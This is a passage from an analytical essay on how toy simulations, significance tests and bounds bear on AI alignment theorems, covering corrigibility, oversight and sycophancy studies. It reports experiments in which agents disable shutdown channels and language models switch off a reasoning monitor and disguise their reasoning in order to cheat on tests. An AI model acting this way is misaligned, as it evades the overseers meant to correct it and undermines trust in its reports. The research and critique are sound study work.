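There is a more basic problem in the definitions. Call the two worlds $w=+1$ and $w=-1$. On a hard input with two actions, A and B, A is better in the first world and B is better in the second. The label names the better action with probability $\tfrac12 + w\varepsilon$. So:

$$\begin{aligned}
w=+1,\ \text{A is better:}\quad P(\text{label A}) &= \tfrac12+\varepsilon\\
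w=-1,\ \text{B is better:}\quad P(\text{label B}) &= \tfrac12-\varepsilon\\
\text{hence, for } w=-1\text{:}\quad P(\text{label A}) &= 1-\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\\
&= \tfrac12+\varepsilon
\end{aligned}$$

Moving to the other world swaps the better action and reverses the bias, and the two changes cancel, so the labels have the same distribution in both worlds. The divergence between the two distributions is therefore zero instead of $\kappa(\varepsilon)$, and no number of labels is enough to distinguish the worlds. The printed lower bound still holds, because the true loss never falls and so stays above it. The oracle result is false, because knowing which inputs are hard doesn't help when the labels on those inputs have the same distribution in both worlds.

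Code that followed the paper's definitions exactly would reveal this in minutes. An oracle learner would name the right world half the time, whether it had 20 labels or 20 million. A program would pass without revealing the problem if it checked only the lower bound, or if its author, writing from memory, coded the label as naming action A, rather than the better action, with probability $\tfrac12+w\varepsilon$. That is presumably the intended definition, and it does give $\kappa(\varepsilon)$. A simulation therefore checks a paper's definitions only if the programmer codes them as written.

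The obvious repair changes what the theorem is about, though. If the label names A with probability $\tfrac12+w\varepsilon$, it favours the better action in both worlds, so the learner only needs enough labels to overcome the noise. Under the definition as printed, the label favours the worse action in one of the worlds, but then no amount of feedback helps, with or without an oracle. Neither version gives an exponential barrier that disappears once the learner knows where to look.

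The third and latest version of Gaikwad's paper, from 15 September 2025, describes a protocol for a synthetic experiment but has placeholders for figures and no results. Gaikwad doesn't claim to have confirmed the theorem by simulation. The paper's listing invites collaborators for larger experiments, but even the small one would have been worth running.

An earlier version from the same month was largely a different paper, with a different theorem. It defined the alignment gap as the average of proxy reward minus true reward, and one of its results was that the gap goes to infinity as training pushes harder on the proxy. But it also required both rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. The result assumes that the covariance between the proxy score and the proxy's error stays above some fixed positive number however hard training pushes. That covariance is the rate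 at which the gap grows, so the assumption contradicts the limits on the rewards, and the theorem is true only because no system can meet all its conditions.

A toy case with two answers shows this. Both answers are worthless, but the proxy scores one of them 1 and the other 0, and the starting model chooses each half the time. The gap starts at 0.5 and the covariance at 0.25. At a training pressure of 5, in the paper's units, the gap has risen to 0.993 and the covariance has fallen to 0.007, because the model now almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, which leaves little variation.

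That earlier version reported experiments on language models fine-tuned by five methods. The gap grew with training pressure under all of them, at rates from 0.03 to 0.09 per unit, and Gaikwad concluded that the gap wins "empirically as well as theoretically". Unlike in a toy simulation, the gap could have failed to grow. But the theorem gave a minimum growth rate for light training pressure, equal to a correlation multiplied by the variance of the proxy score, and the results included only the measured rates. Goodhart's law, the old observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, also predicts some kind of growth. Without the correlation and the variance, nobody can tell whether the theorem predicted anything that Goodhart's law didn't.

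### What the theorem leaves open

The argument about built-in assumptions applies only to what the theorem settles. A simulation can still measure what the theorem leaves open, such as how loose the bound is. Gaikwad's theorem guarantees that the majority voter's loss stays above the bound but doesn't determine by how much. With labels generated as intended in the proof, the actual loss is twice the bound at 100 labels, 18 times at 1,000 and about 300 times at 2,000. These factors can help a theorist decide whether to look for a better proof, though they describe the two invented worlds and not any real feedback process.

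Simulations can also test typical cases when a theorem covers only the worst one. For example, Yao showed that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete. A researcher could follow this up by generating thousands of random policies and timing a checker on each. If the checker were fast on nearly all of them, the theorem would look less alarming, but the researcher would still need to show that companies' policies resemble the random ones.

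A more interesting use is to break an assumption on purpose. In Bengio and colleagues' slot-machine simulation, someone could delete the true string of ten digits from the guardrail's list, leave the other 1,023, and count how often the bound fails. The theorem doesn't determine the result, so we could learn something new by running the program. If a list containing a string close to the true one worked almost as well, the bridging claim would require much less than a perfect account of the world.

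Gaikwad's appendix does something similar on paper, replacing the perfect oracle with a fallible flagger. If the flagger catches a fraction $\tau$ of the hard inputs, the learner has to draw $1/(\alpha\tau)$ inputs on average to find one. If one input in twenty is hard, that means 20 draws with a perfect flagger and 25 with one that catches 80%. A flagger that flags easy inputs as often as hard ones is useless. A simulation could cover the cases in between, where false alarms mix labels from easy inputs into the count. The results would show how good a flagger has to be, and someone would then have to find out whether any real flagger is that good.

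### Agents that have to learn

The hardest case for the argument is a simulation whose agents learn their behaviour. Many theorems describe an optimal agent, one that does whatever maximises its reward. Training doesn't always find the optimum, so a trained agent doesn't satisfy the assumptions by construction, and the second premise fails.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, provides a good example. An AI is corrigible if its goal gives it no incentive to avoid correction or shutdown through the proper channels. Most goals do give it one, because an AI that has been shut down can't achieve anything. Hudson's method turns a goal into a corrigible version of itself in three steps:

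1. Give the agent a free option to refuse any correction. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of blocking corrections, such as unplugging the off-switch.
2. Reward each action immediately with the long-run value that the original goal would assign to it if the agent refused corrections. Pay this amount whether or not the agent refuses, and make the agent care about nothing beyond this immediate reward.
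3. Add a small bonus for accepting corrections.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to the agent if it refuses corrections, and 8 if it unplugs the off-switch first. With a bonus of 1 for accepting corrections, doing the task and refusing them still earns 10, unplugging the switch earns at most 9, and doing the task while accepting corrections earns 11. The best choice is to do the task, accept corrections and leave the switch alone. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding correction for its own sake, and remarks that the proofs largely follow from the definitions. A program that calculated the optimal action in a small world would therefore inevitably agree with the theorem, as any other toy simulation would.

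Hudson trained neural networks instead. In the first experiment, an agent in a grid has to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile has a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile is a proper shutdown channel and the other isn't. The agent can press a button to disable either tile, and it can also refuse a shutdown from the proper one. It should disable only the improper tile. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times, and these are the percentages of runs with both tiles active at the start:

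| Type of agent | Accepted proper shutdown | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |
| Standard training | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |

Since the signal comes only 90% of the time, 89% is about as high as the first figure could go. In the last row, agents that couldn't refuse a shutdown mostly learned to disable the tile, which is the behaviour that the option to refuse without penalty is meant to prevent.

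Training didn't always find the optimum, either. The agents with a large shutdown reward earned 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal. If the tile failed to shut them down, their best move was to step back onto it. Hudson reports that they walked on to the goal instead, so a prediction based on a theorem about optimal agents would have been wrong.

So these experiments could have failed, and their success is evidence that ordinary training can produce the behaviour in the theorem, at least in small networks. It's weaker evidence than the table suggests. Under the transformation, an action that accepts corrections always gets more reward than the same action with a refusal, so it would be odd if the agents had not learned to accept them. The comparison is also uneven, because the transformed agents got a bonus of 8 for every accepting action, while the agents in the third and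 fourth rows got their reward only when a shutdown actually happened, and more frequent rewards are easier to learn from. In a second experiment, where agents gather fruit, Hudson gives less frequent reward as the likely reason that a large reward for accepting updates worked less well when fruit was scarce (74% of updates accepted, against 95% with the transformation). Giving the other agents the same frequent bonus would have separated the effect of the transformation from that of reward frequency.

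The theorem's assumption that the reward is the exact long-run value of each action was in real doubt. Hudson's agents had to learn to predict that value, and the prediction served as the reward. The results suggest that such predictions can be good enough in a small grid. The grid also guarantees that the agent loses nothing by refusing and that the proper channel is clearly marked, two assumptions that a bridging claim about a deployed AI would have to defend. The likelihood ratio for that bridging claim is a bit above 1, because failure in so simple a setting would have been discouraging, but it can't be far above 1, because the grid guaranteed those two assumptions.

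An August 2026 version of the paper adds a test on large language models. Hudson gave three models 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. A second model monitored their reasoning, and Hudson warned them in the prompt that their code wouldn't run if the monitor caught them planning to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average. With the corrigible version of the goal in the prompt, the figure fell to 1%.

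This test used trained models from real developers instead of the grid, but the likelihood ratio is again close to 1, this time because of the wording of the prompt. The corrigible prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions will leave the monitor on whether or not the theory behind the prompt is sound.

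The models also almost stopped disguising their reasoning, from 17% of the time when they could disable the monitor to 0.1% under the corrigible prompt. That looks more promising, since the goal in the corrigible prompt didn't mention disguise. However, the other prompts set the goal of passing the tests "without getting caught by the monitor", and the corrigible prompt left those words out. Hudson could check both results with a plain prompt that kept the original goal and added an instruction to leave the monitor on. Hudson does say that the test works only at the level of the prompt, and suggests applying the transformation in training next.

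### Experiments or inferences

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a computer simulation is a kind of experiment. Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that it isn't. They hold that scientists can learn about the world only through discovery, where they interfere with a system and observe what happens, or inference, where they draw new conclusions from what they already know. In their view, a simulation is a very long inference made of very simple steps, and whatever it shows about the outside world was implicit in its assumptions.

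Monte Carlo simulations look more like experiments than other simulations do, because they use random numbers and nobody knows the exact output before running them. One example estimates $\pi/4$, which is about 0.7854, by averaging a function over random points. With 100 points, the estimate was 0.816 from one random seed and 0.773 from another. With 10,000 points, the estimates were 0.785 and 0.787, both close to the value already fixed by the mathematics. Likewise, changing the random seed in a toy simulation of an alignment theory varies the estimates, but they still converge on a value fixed by the theory's assumptions.

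People can still learn something new from an inference. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that simulations are arguments and that people learn from them for this reason. A person can accept assumptions for years without seeing what follows from them. The cancelling signs in Gaikwad's definitions are an example.

Others resist this view. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but denies that people use them or learn from them as they do from arguments. It proposes calling them "surrogate experiments", which people knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* emphasises how much expertise goes into deciding which simulation results to trust. For example, a climate model can't represent individual clouds,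 so its builders add approximate rules for cloudiness that don't come straight from the basic theory. *Les simulations sont-elles des expériences numériques?* (2016) takes a middle position, arguing that a simulation's resemblance to an experiment gives a scientist at most the illusion of conducting one, but that a simulation sometimes yields as much new empirical knowledge as an experiment would.

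For a toy simulation of an alignment theorem, it makes little difference whether simulations are inferences or surrogate experiments. If the simulation is an inference, it starts from the theorem's assumptions and can't test them. If it is a surrogate experiment, the system under study is a program that the theorist wrote, and the theorist still has to argue that trained models are like it. The point about climate models doesn't help much either, because a toy simulation usually contains only the theorem's assumptions and no approximate rules drawn from observation.

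Hudson's grid experiments are harder to place in this dispute because they put a real neural network in a simulated environment. Unlike a simulated pendulum, the trained network actually exists. Hudson built a system, interfered with it and observed what it did, which is discovery in Beisbart and Norton's terms. The experiments therefore give direct evidence about small trained networks, but they give evidence about AI systems in offices and data centres only to the extent that the grid resembles those places in the ways that matter.

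### What toy models are good for

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, the best-known toy model in social science, produced its result without any measurements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Schelling represented two groups of people on a chessboard. Each person was happy if a certain share of their neighbours belonged to their own group, and unhappy people moved to empty squares. He found that even a mild preference for similar neighbours could turn a mixed board into a fully segregated one.

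The model refutes the general claim that segregation requires strong prejudice. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and it can be an invented one if the claim was supposed to hold for every possible society. The model can't explain why any particular city is segregated, because that would take evidence about the people who live there.

Alignment theory has a similar case. Hudson describes the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an AI tries to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. The AI accepts being switched off because the human's decision to do so is evidence that stopping is best. Garber and colleagues later studied a version in which the players have only partial information, and there the AI doesn't always accept. Although both games are toy models, the second refutes the idea that uncertainty about human wishes is enough, by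 itself, to make an AI accept shutdown. It also suggests measuring what a real AI system knows that its overseer doesn't.

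## P-values in simulation studies

Researchers who use a toy simulation to measure what a theorem leaves open usually compare the simulation's output under two settings, and reviewers eventually ask whether the difference is statistically significant. When the simulation takes only seconds to run, statistical significance depends mostly on how many times the author ran it.

Ecologists have already had this argument. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, give two reasons for their title:

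1. The modeller chooses the number of runs, and with enough runs any difference, however trivial, produces a tiny p-value.
2. The null hypothesis is that the settings make no difference. The modeller programmed the settings to be different, so they know the null hypothesis is false before they start.

Their main example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Marzloff and colleagues, who built the model, wanted to know whether it mattered which of three standard formulas described the lobsters' feeding. They ran the model about 24,000 times in all and applied a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ on several outcomes at once. The result was F = 67.5, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. They conceded that the p-value was so small because of the number of runs. They compared the results by eye instead and concluded that the choice of formula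 had little effect.

The published numbers support them. With 2 and 23,997 degrees of freedom, the share of the variation that the formulas account for is roughly

$$\frac{2 \times 67.5}{2 \times 67.5 + 23{,}997} \approx 0.0056,$$

or about 0.6%. This is only a rough conversion, because it treats a multivariate test as if it had a single outcome. With 240 runs and the same share of variation, the p-value would have been about 0.5.

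White and colleagues agree that Marzloff and colleagues were right to ignore the p-value, but object to their judging the difference by eye. They think Marzloff and colleagues should have decided beforehand how large a difference would matter to a reef, and then measured the difference.

### How the number of runs sets the p-value

Suppose an author runs a program $n$ times under each of two settings. The outputs have standard deviation $\sigma$ under both, and the two averages differ by $\delta\sigma$, so $\delta$ is the difference in standard deviations. An average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

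$$z = \frac{\delta\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

The author can't change $\delta$ without changing the model, but can make $n$ as large as they like. Take $\delta = 0.02$, a difference so small that a random run from the higher group beats a random run from the lower one only 50.6% of the time. If the measured difference equals the true one, the results are:

| Runs per setting | z | p-value | 95% interval for δ |
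|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.068 to 0.108 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.16 | −0.008 to 0.048 |
| 100,000 | 4.47 | 0.000008 | 0.011 to 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.14 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.017 to 0.023 |

An author who wants p = 0.05 can solve the equation for $n$ and run the program about 19,200 times per setting.

The last column is more useful. Suppose the author had decided in advance that a difference below 0.1 standard deviations wouldn't matter. By 10,000 runs the whole interval is below 0.1, so the difference is negligible by that standard. Further runs confirm this, while the p-value falls from unremarkable to extremely small.

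### Where the critique is too strong

The second argument is weaker than the first, because programming a difference into a model doesn't guarantee a difference in its output. For example, the differences between the two worlds in Gaikwad's theorem about biased feedback cancel under the definitions as printed. Someone who coded these worlds would expect the feedback labels to differ, but the null hypothesis that they don't would be exactly true.

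A significance test would be somewhat useful here, since it would keep failing to find a difference, but a confidence interval would be better. With a million labels from each world, the interval would typically put the difference within about 0.14 percentage points of zero, while the author expected 20 points.

The second argument is strongest when the effect is an input to the simulation. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulates 847 workflows to study how groups of AI agents degrade over long periods, and takes its ground truth from the simulation's parameters. Testing whether drift occurs in this simulation would only recover what the parameters already fixed.

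*Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models* (Secchi and Seri, 2016) addresses the opposite problem, too few runs. Secchi and Seri reviewed 75 simulations of interacting individuals from management and social-science journals for statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. They judged 42 underpowered, 10 overpowered and only 4 about right, and couldn't calculate power for the other 19. These judgments rest on assumed effect sizes because the real ones were unknown. Secchi and Seri recommend 95% power at a significance level of 0.01. Detecting a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) between two settings then takes about 875 runs of each. They also note that extra runs can be a burden for slow models, and warn that too many runs make trivial effects look significant.

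This is closer to the ecologists' position than it looks. A power calculation requires the modeller to name an effect size before choosing the number of runs. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) presents software that works this way, tying the number of runs to the smallest difference of interest. Once the modeller has named that difference, they can compare it directly with the estimate and its interval, and it's hard to see what the significance test adds.

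Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, agrees that the size of an effect matters much more than its existence, and adds that modellers should describe the whole distribution of outputs, especially when it is far from a bell curve. This matters for safety because comparing only averages can hide rare, large losses. If one simulated guardrail allows a loss of $1 in every run, and another allows a loss of $1,000 in one run out of a thousand, their average losses are identical.

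*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) reports that journals and referees still frequently demand p-values for simulations. Lofgren and colleagues urge authors to push back, and they propose a stopping rule instead. After each run, the author divides the variance of the output by its mean, and stops once this ratio has changed by less than a preset amount for a preset number of runs in a row.

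The rule at least gives a reason for the number of runs, but variance divided by mean depends on the units. Recording losses in cents instead of dollars makes the figure 100 times larger, so the same simulation could stop at a different point. The rule could also stop the simulation before a rare disaster has happened.

White and colleagues don't want to ban statistics from simulation. They list several good uses:

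- **Dividing up the variation.** Corell and colleagues simulated how far larvae drift in the Baltic Sea under 216 combinations of conditions. They used an analysis of variance to find which factors mattered most, and didn't use it to test whether the conditions differed.
- **Planning a real study.** A modeller can simulate the measurement process to see how much data an experiment needs. If a theory predicts that an overseer catches a cheating AI 62% of the time and the true figure is 55%, an experiment would need about 380 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy at the usual 5% level.
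- **Comparing a simulation with real data.** Here the null hypothesis might be true, and real data are limited. They caution that standard tests have pitfalls in this setting too.

### What to report instead

Researchers should first report the size of the effect and compare it with a threshold they set before seeing the results. Sometimes the theory supplies that threshold. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method for holding an AI agent's rate of ethical violations to a chosen target, and tests it in text-based games in which people have labelled events for harm, deception and so on. In one game, with ten random seeds, a target of 10% gave a measured rate of 10.9 ± 2.7%. A target of 5% gave 6.2%, and the paper suggests that 100 steps were too few for a temporary term in its theorem to become negligible. Running the game for longer would test that explanation.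 A p-value for the difference between using the method and not using it would have been much less informative than these comparisons with the target.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) also reports magnitudes. It varies the correlation between a simulated AI's values and their alignment scores, with 50 runs per setting, and finds that average final fitness stays between about 0.39 and 0.43. The paper calls this minimal variation. A million runs could make the variation highly statistically significant, but that wouldn't make the description wrong. The description would have been less subjective if the paper had used a threshold chosen beforehand.

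The second thing to report is the Monte Carlo standard error, which measures how much a result would vary if the author repeated the whole simulation with different random numbers. For an average over $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $s$, and for a proportion $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Monte Carlo standard error is easy to calculate, but authors rarely report it. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from a leading medical-statistics journal, and 93 didn't mention it. Of the 87 that stated the number of runs, only four gave any reason for that number.

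An author can also use the formula to choose the number of runs. Estimating a harm rate near 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes $0.01 \times 0.99 / 0.001^2 = 9{,}900$ runs. Reporting the standard error takes little space, as *A Bayesian likely responder approach for the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2025) shows. It used 200 runs to check how often a method's intervals contained the true value. They did so about 95% of the time, and the paper reported a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which was small compared with the differences it discussed.

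The formula fails when the program never violates the bound, which happens often in alignment theory. It then gives a standard error of zero, as if violations were known to be impossible. A better summary is the 95% upper limit on the violation rate, which is about $3/n$ when there are no violations in $n$ runs. For 10,000 runs without a violation, that is 0.03%.

To test sensitivity to the parameters, Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together in every combination, because changing one at a time can miss interactions. If running every combination would take too long, they suggest predicting the result for an untried combination from the ones already run, then running it to check the prediction. *Tidy simulation* (2025) treats the factors an author varied as among the most important things to show readers.

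Gaikwad's protocol for a synthetic experiment rightly varies the parameters and reports medians with 90% intervals instead of p-values. It specifies three values for the share of hard inputs, two for the strength of the bias and two for the number of dimensions, which makes 12 combinations. According to the theory, the number of labels an oracle learner needs varies by a factor of 40 across these combinations, so a graph for only one of them could be very misleading. However, the protocol uses only ten seeds per combination, which is too few for a program that takes so little compute, because the middle 90% of ten results is nearly the same as their full range.

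### P-values in alignment theory

Alignment theorists may be less prone to this mistake than ecologists were. It is hard to find a clear case from 2025 or 2026 of a formal alignment theory paper that reports p-values on purely toy output. Some theory papers avoid the issue by running no experiments. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) answers "NA" to a checklist question about statistical significance, on the grounds that it's a theory paper.

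The nearest case is Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, which isn't a pure toy because its main comparison uses transcripts from language models. It sets out to support a "Second Law of Intelligence", according to which AI systems drift away from human goals unless people keep working to prevent it. A classifier sorts a model's responses into five kinds of behaviour, and "ethical entropy" measures how evenly they are spread:

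$$S = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of responses of kind $g$. In one simulated case study of a chatbot, the entropy of the base model rose from 0.32 ± 0.05 to 0.68 ± 0.08 over 500 interactions. The paper gives p < 10⁻¹² from 20 trials.

The p-value is small because the effect is large, not because a huge number of runs made a trivial difference significant. The rise of 0.36 is more than five standard deviations, and if the two sets of measurements are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.40. The paper reports enough for a reader to see this.

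The problem is the meaning of the numbers, which the p-value can't establish. A model that gave the same kind of harmful response every time would have zero entropy, as would a model that always behaved well. The drift rates are also odd. Fadli puts the drift of the base models at about 0.013 per step and tracks models for over 1,000 steps. At that rate entropy would rise by about 13, but with five categories it can't exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Starting from zero, a model would reach the base models' average final value of 0.70 in about 54 steps, so the rate can describe only an early phase, not sustained drift.

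The paper reports that tuned models end up with much lower entropy than base models in all four model families, with p < 0.001 for each. Twenty trials of a model are good evidence about that model, but a test of a law about AI systems in general has a sample of only four families. A two-sided sign test on four results in the same direction gives p = 0.125.

### When runs are expensive

The case against p-values depends on runs costing almost nothing and on the experimenter having written the behaviour. Neither is true of trained models. A training run can cost anything from a few dollars to many millions, and two runs that differ only in random seed can produce models that behave differently. Nobody can determine the result by reading the code before the run, so the hypothesis that a method makes no difference could be true.

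*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is a good example of a test with a purpose. It studies whether training models with known flaws, such as sycophancy, to be more consistent reduces or worsens those flaws. It tries seven methods on four kinds of flawed model, mostly with 20 to 27 runs per combination, and counts the runs in which misalignment fell. If a method had no effect, misalignment should fall in about half the runs.

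One method reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs (p = 0.000002), but reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 (p = 0.0004), which means it usually made sycophancy worse. With 28 comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance, so the paper divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 28 and requires p below 0.0018. Another method reduced sycophancy in 6 of 27 runs (p = 0.006), which is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.0018.

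Even here, the test doesn't measure the size of the effect, since 20 tiny improvements would give the same p-value as 20 large ones. An interval for the proportion would also help. If 2 runs out of 20 improve, the 95% interval is roughly 1% to 32%, which shows that the method usually backfires on sycophancy but leaves how often quite uncertain.

Many experiments have far fewer runs. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on insecure code with three seeds gave misaligned answers 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of the time, and the untouched model never did. The first seed's rate is more than twice the second's, but the difference could easily be noise from the evaluation, since their intervals are 0.25% to 11.75% and 0% to 4.25%.

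The three runs average 2.9%. With three runs, a standard 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, instead of the usual 1.96. That gives a range of −0.2% to 6.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. The conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against this kind of symmetric error bar. Printing all three results is usually clearest when there are only three runs.

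The same checklist asks authors to state what their error bars capture, for example the random starting point of training or the choice of test data, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The first of these matters a great deal for trained models. Suppose an experimenter trains $k$ models and asks each a fresh random set of $m$ questions. If $s_T$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $s_Q$ is the standard deviation between answers from one model, the standard error of the overall average is

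$$\sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{k} + \frac{s_Q^2}{km}}.$$

Suppose the average failure rate is 5%, so that $s_Q$ is about 22 percentage points, and that failure rates vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing three models on 1,000 questions each gives a standard error of 1.22 points. Asking each model 100,000 questions only lowers it to 1.16, while training 12 models and asking each 1,000 questions lowers it to 0.61. Adding questions is usually easier than training more models, but the very narrow error bars that can be reported this way apply only to the particular models tested, not to the training method.

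*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats evaluations as experiments whose precision researchers should quantify, and gives guidance on the part of the uncertainty that depends on the questions. That may be all an experimenter needs for a claim about one finished model, such as the one a company is about to release. Testing a theory that predicts what a training method does also requires measuring the part that doesn't depend on the questions.

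Small networks fall in between, since they take little compute to train but nobody writes their behaviour by hand. The corrigibility transformation made the agents in Hudson's grid far more likely to accept a proper shutdown, which is clear without a significance test. They also disabled the proper tile less often (3%, against 11% with standard training), but this difference is less certain. If each figure comes from 64 runs, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −1 to 17 percentage points, so it could be due to chance.

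Working out beforehand how small an effect an experiment could detect helps readers avoid mistaking "no significant effect" for "no effect". *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests whether AI agents persuade, deceive or coerce one another, reports the smallest effects it has at least an 80% chance of detecting. It corrects for up to 216 comparisons and notes where even a 40-point effect would be too small to detect reliably. For a simple comparison of two groups of 100 runs with rates near 50%, correcting for 216 comparisons raises the smallest detectable difference from about 20 points to about 32.

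*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) criticizes mainstream AI research for shallow uncertainty reporting and a focus on average performance, and argues that alignment has to deal with worst cases. Worst cases are hard to rule out with few training runs. If an experimenter trains 20 models and none turns out dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the share of training runs that would produce a dangerous model is still about 14%.

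## Whether a bound says anything that could be false

A measurement on a trained model, however precise, can count against a theory only if the theory rules something out. A theorem with a valid proof can't be false, but combined with the claim that a real system meets its assumptions, it restricts what people should observe in that system. These restrictions are severe for some theories and so weak for others that no plausible observation would contradict them.

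A bound is tight if some system that meets the assumptions comes close to it, and loose if all such systems stay far from it. It is vacuous if it excludes only what was already impossible or implausible. "The error rate is at most 130%" is vacuous because error rates can't exceed 100%. "The overseer will miss at least 0.1% of cheating attempts" is also vacuous, because it excludes only a nearly perfect overseer, which nobody expected.

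Data that satisfy a loose bound are weak evidence. Suppose a theory implies that an overseer misses at least 2% of cheating attempts, and an experiment finds 12%. If everyone already expected a figure between 5% and 40%, the result was going to satisfy the bound whether or not the bridging claim, that the overseer meets the theory's assumptions, was true. Let $q$ be the probability that a result satisfies the bound if the bridging claim is false. If the claim is true, the result is certain to satisfy the bound, so a result that does so multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by $1/q$. Satisfying a bound that excludes half of the plausible results doubles the odds, and satisfying one that excludes 95% multiplies them by 20. In the overseer example $q$ is about 1, so the result barely changes the odds. More trials would make the 12% estimate more precise without changing $q$.

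### What would count against each kind of theory

A universal guarantee is false if even one case meets its assumptions and violates its conclusion. For instance, the guardrail theorem of Bengio and colleagues would be false if a guardrail had the true theory on its list, used a small enough $\alpha$, and still broke the bound more often than $\delta$ allows. If a deployed guardrail broke the bound, the bridging claim would be the most likely error, since proofs are wrong less often than assumptions are. The constants have to be fixed beforehand, though. Nayebi's guarantee for corrigible agents depends on two error terms, and if nobody has put numbers on them, a defender can explain any failure rate by saying the errors must have been large.

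A worst-case lower bound is much harder to contradict, since ordinary well-behaved systems don't count against it. Only a method that beats the bound on the hard instances would refute it.

The bound's relevance depends on how common such instances are. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables when they check chip designs. If hard instances force a loss of 0.5 but make up one task in a thousand, they add only 0.0005 to the average loss. That is reassuring if tasks arrive at random, but not if an adversary picks them or if the hard ones are also the dangerous ones. Drawing a practical conclusion from a worst-case theorem therefore requires evidence about which instances occur and what happens on them.

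Results above or below the curve can count against a scaling form such as Engels's, but only if the curve's parameters come from the theory or from a fit to other data. A curve with enough free parameters will pass near almost any set of points.

An experimenter can test a proposed mechanism by changing the supposed cause. Shapira and colleagues attribute rising sycophancy to a correlation between agreement and reward among the starting model's answers. An experimenter could choose training data that removes this correlation. If sycophancy still rose as much as before, something else would have to be causing it.

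### How learning theory dealt with vacuous bounds

Machine-learning theorists have faced this problem before, in trying to explain why neural networks generalize, meaning that they do well on data they didn't train on. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give one of the simplest bounds. For errors between 0 and 1 and $m$ independent training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

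$$\text{error on new data} - \text{error on training data} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability that the theorist gave model $h$ before seeing the data. A natural choice gives short descriptions more probability, so that a model that takes $C$ bits to write down has $\ln(1/P(h))$ of about $C\ln 2$.

For a network with a million 32-bit weights trained on 60,000 images, the right-hand side is about 13.6, so the theorem guarantees that the error on new images is at most 1,360 percentage points higher than on the training images. To bring the guaranteed gap below 10 points, the whole network would have to be described in about 1,700 bits. Older bounds based on other measures of complexity have the same problem, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes largely to the huge number of parameters in modern models.

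Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds* (2017) was an exception to this pattern. They trained small networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network, and searched for a distribution that kept the bound low. For a network with about half a million weights, the bound on the error was 16% and the measured error was about 3%. When they trained on random labels, the bound rose above 100%. The bound was loose, but it distinguished a network that had learned something from one that had only memorized its training data.

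Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) then argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that one popular kind of proof could never explain why deep networks generalize. These proofs use uniform convergence, which means they bound the largest gap between training and test error over a whole set of models. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. It did well on new points. But when they moved each training point onto the other sphere, the network got nearly all of the moved points wrong, even though those points looked like an ordinary sample. So for any training set, there was a typical-looking data set on which the trained network failed. A uniform convergence bound has to allow for such pairs of network and data set, which makes it nearly vacuous even if it considers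 only the models that training produces.

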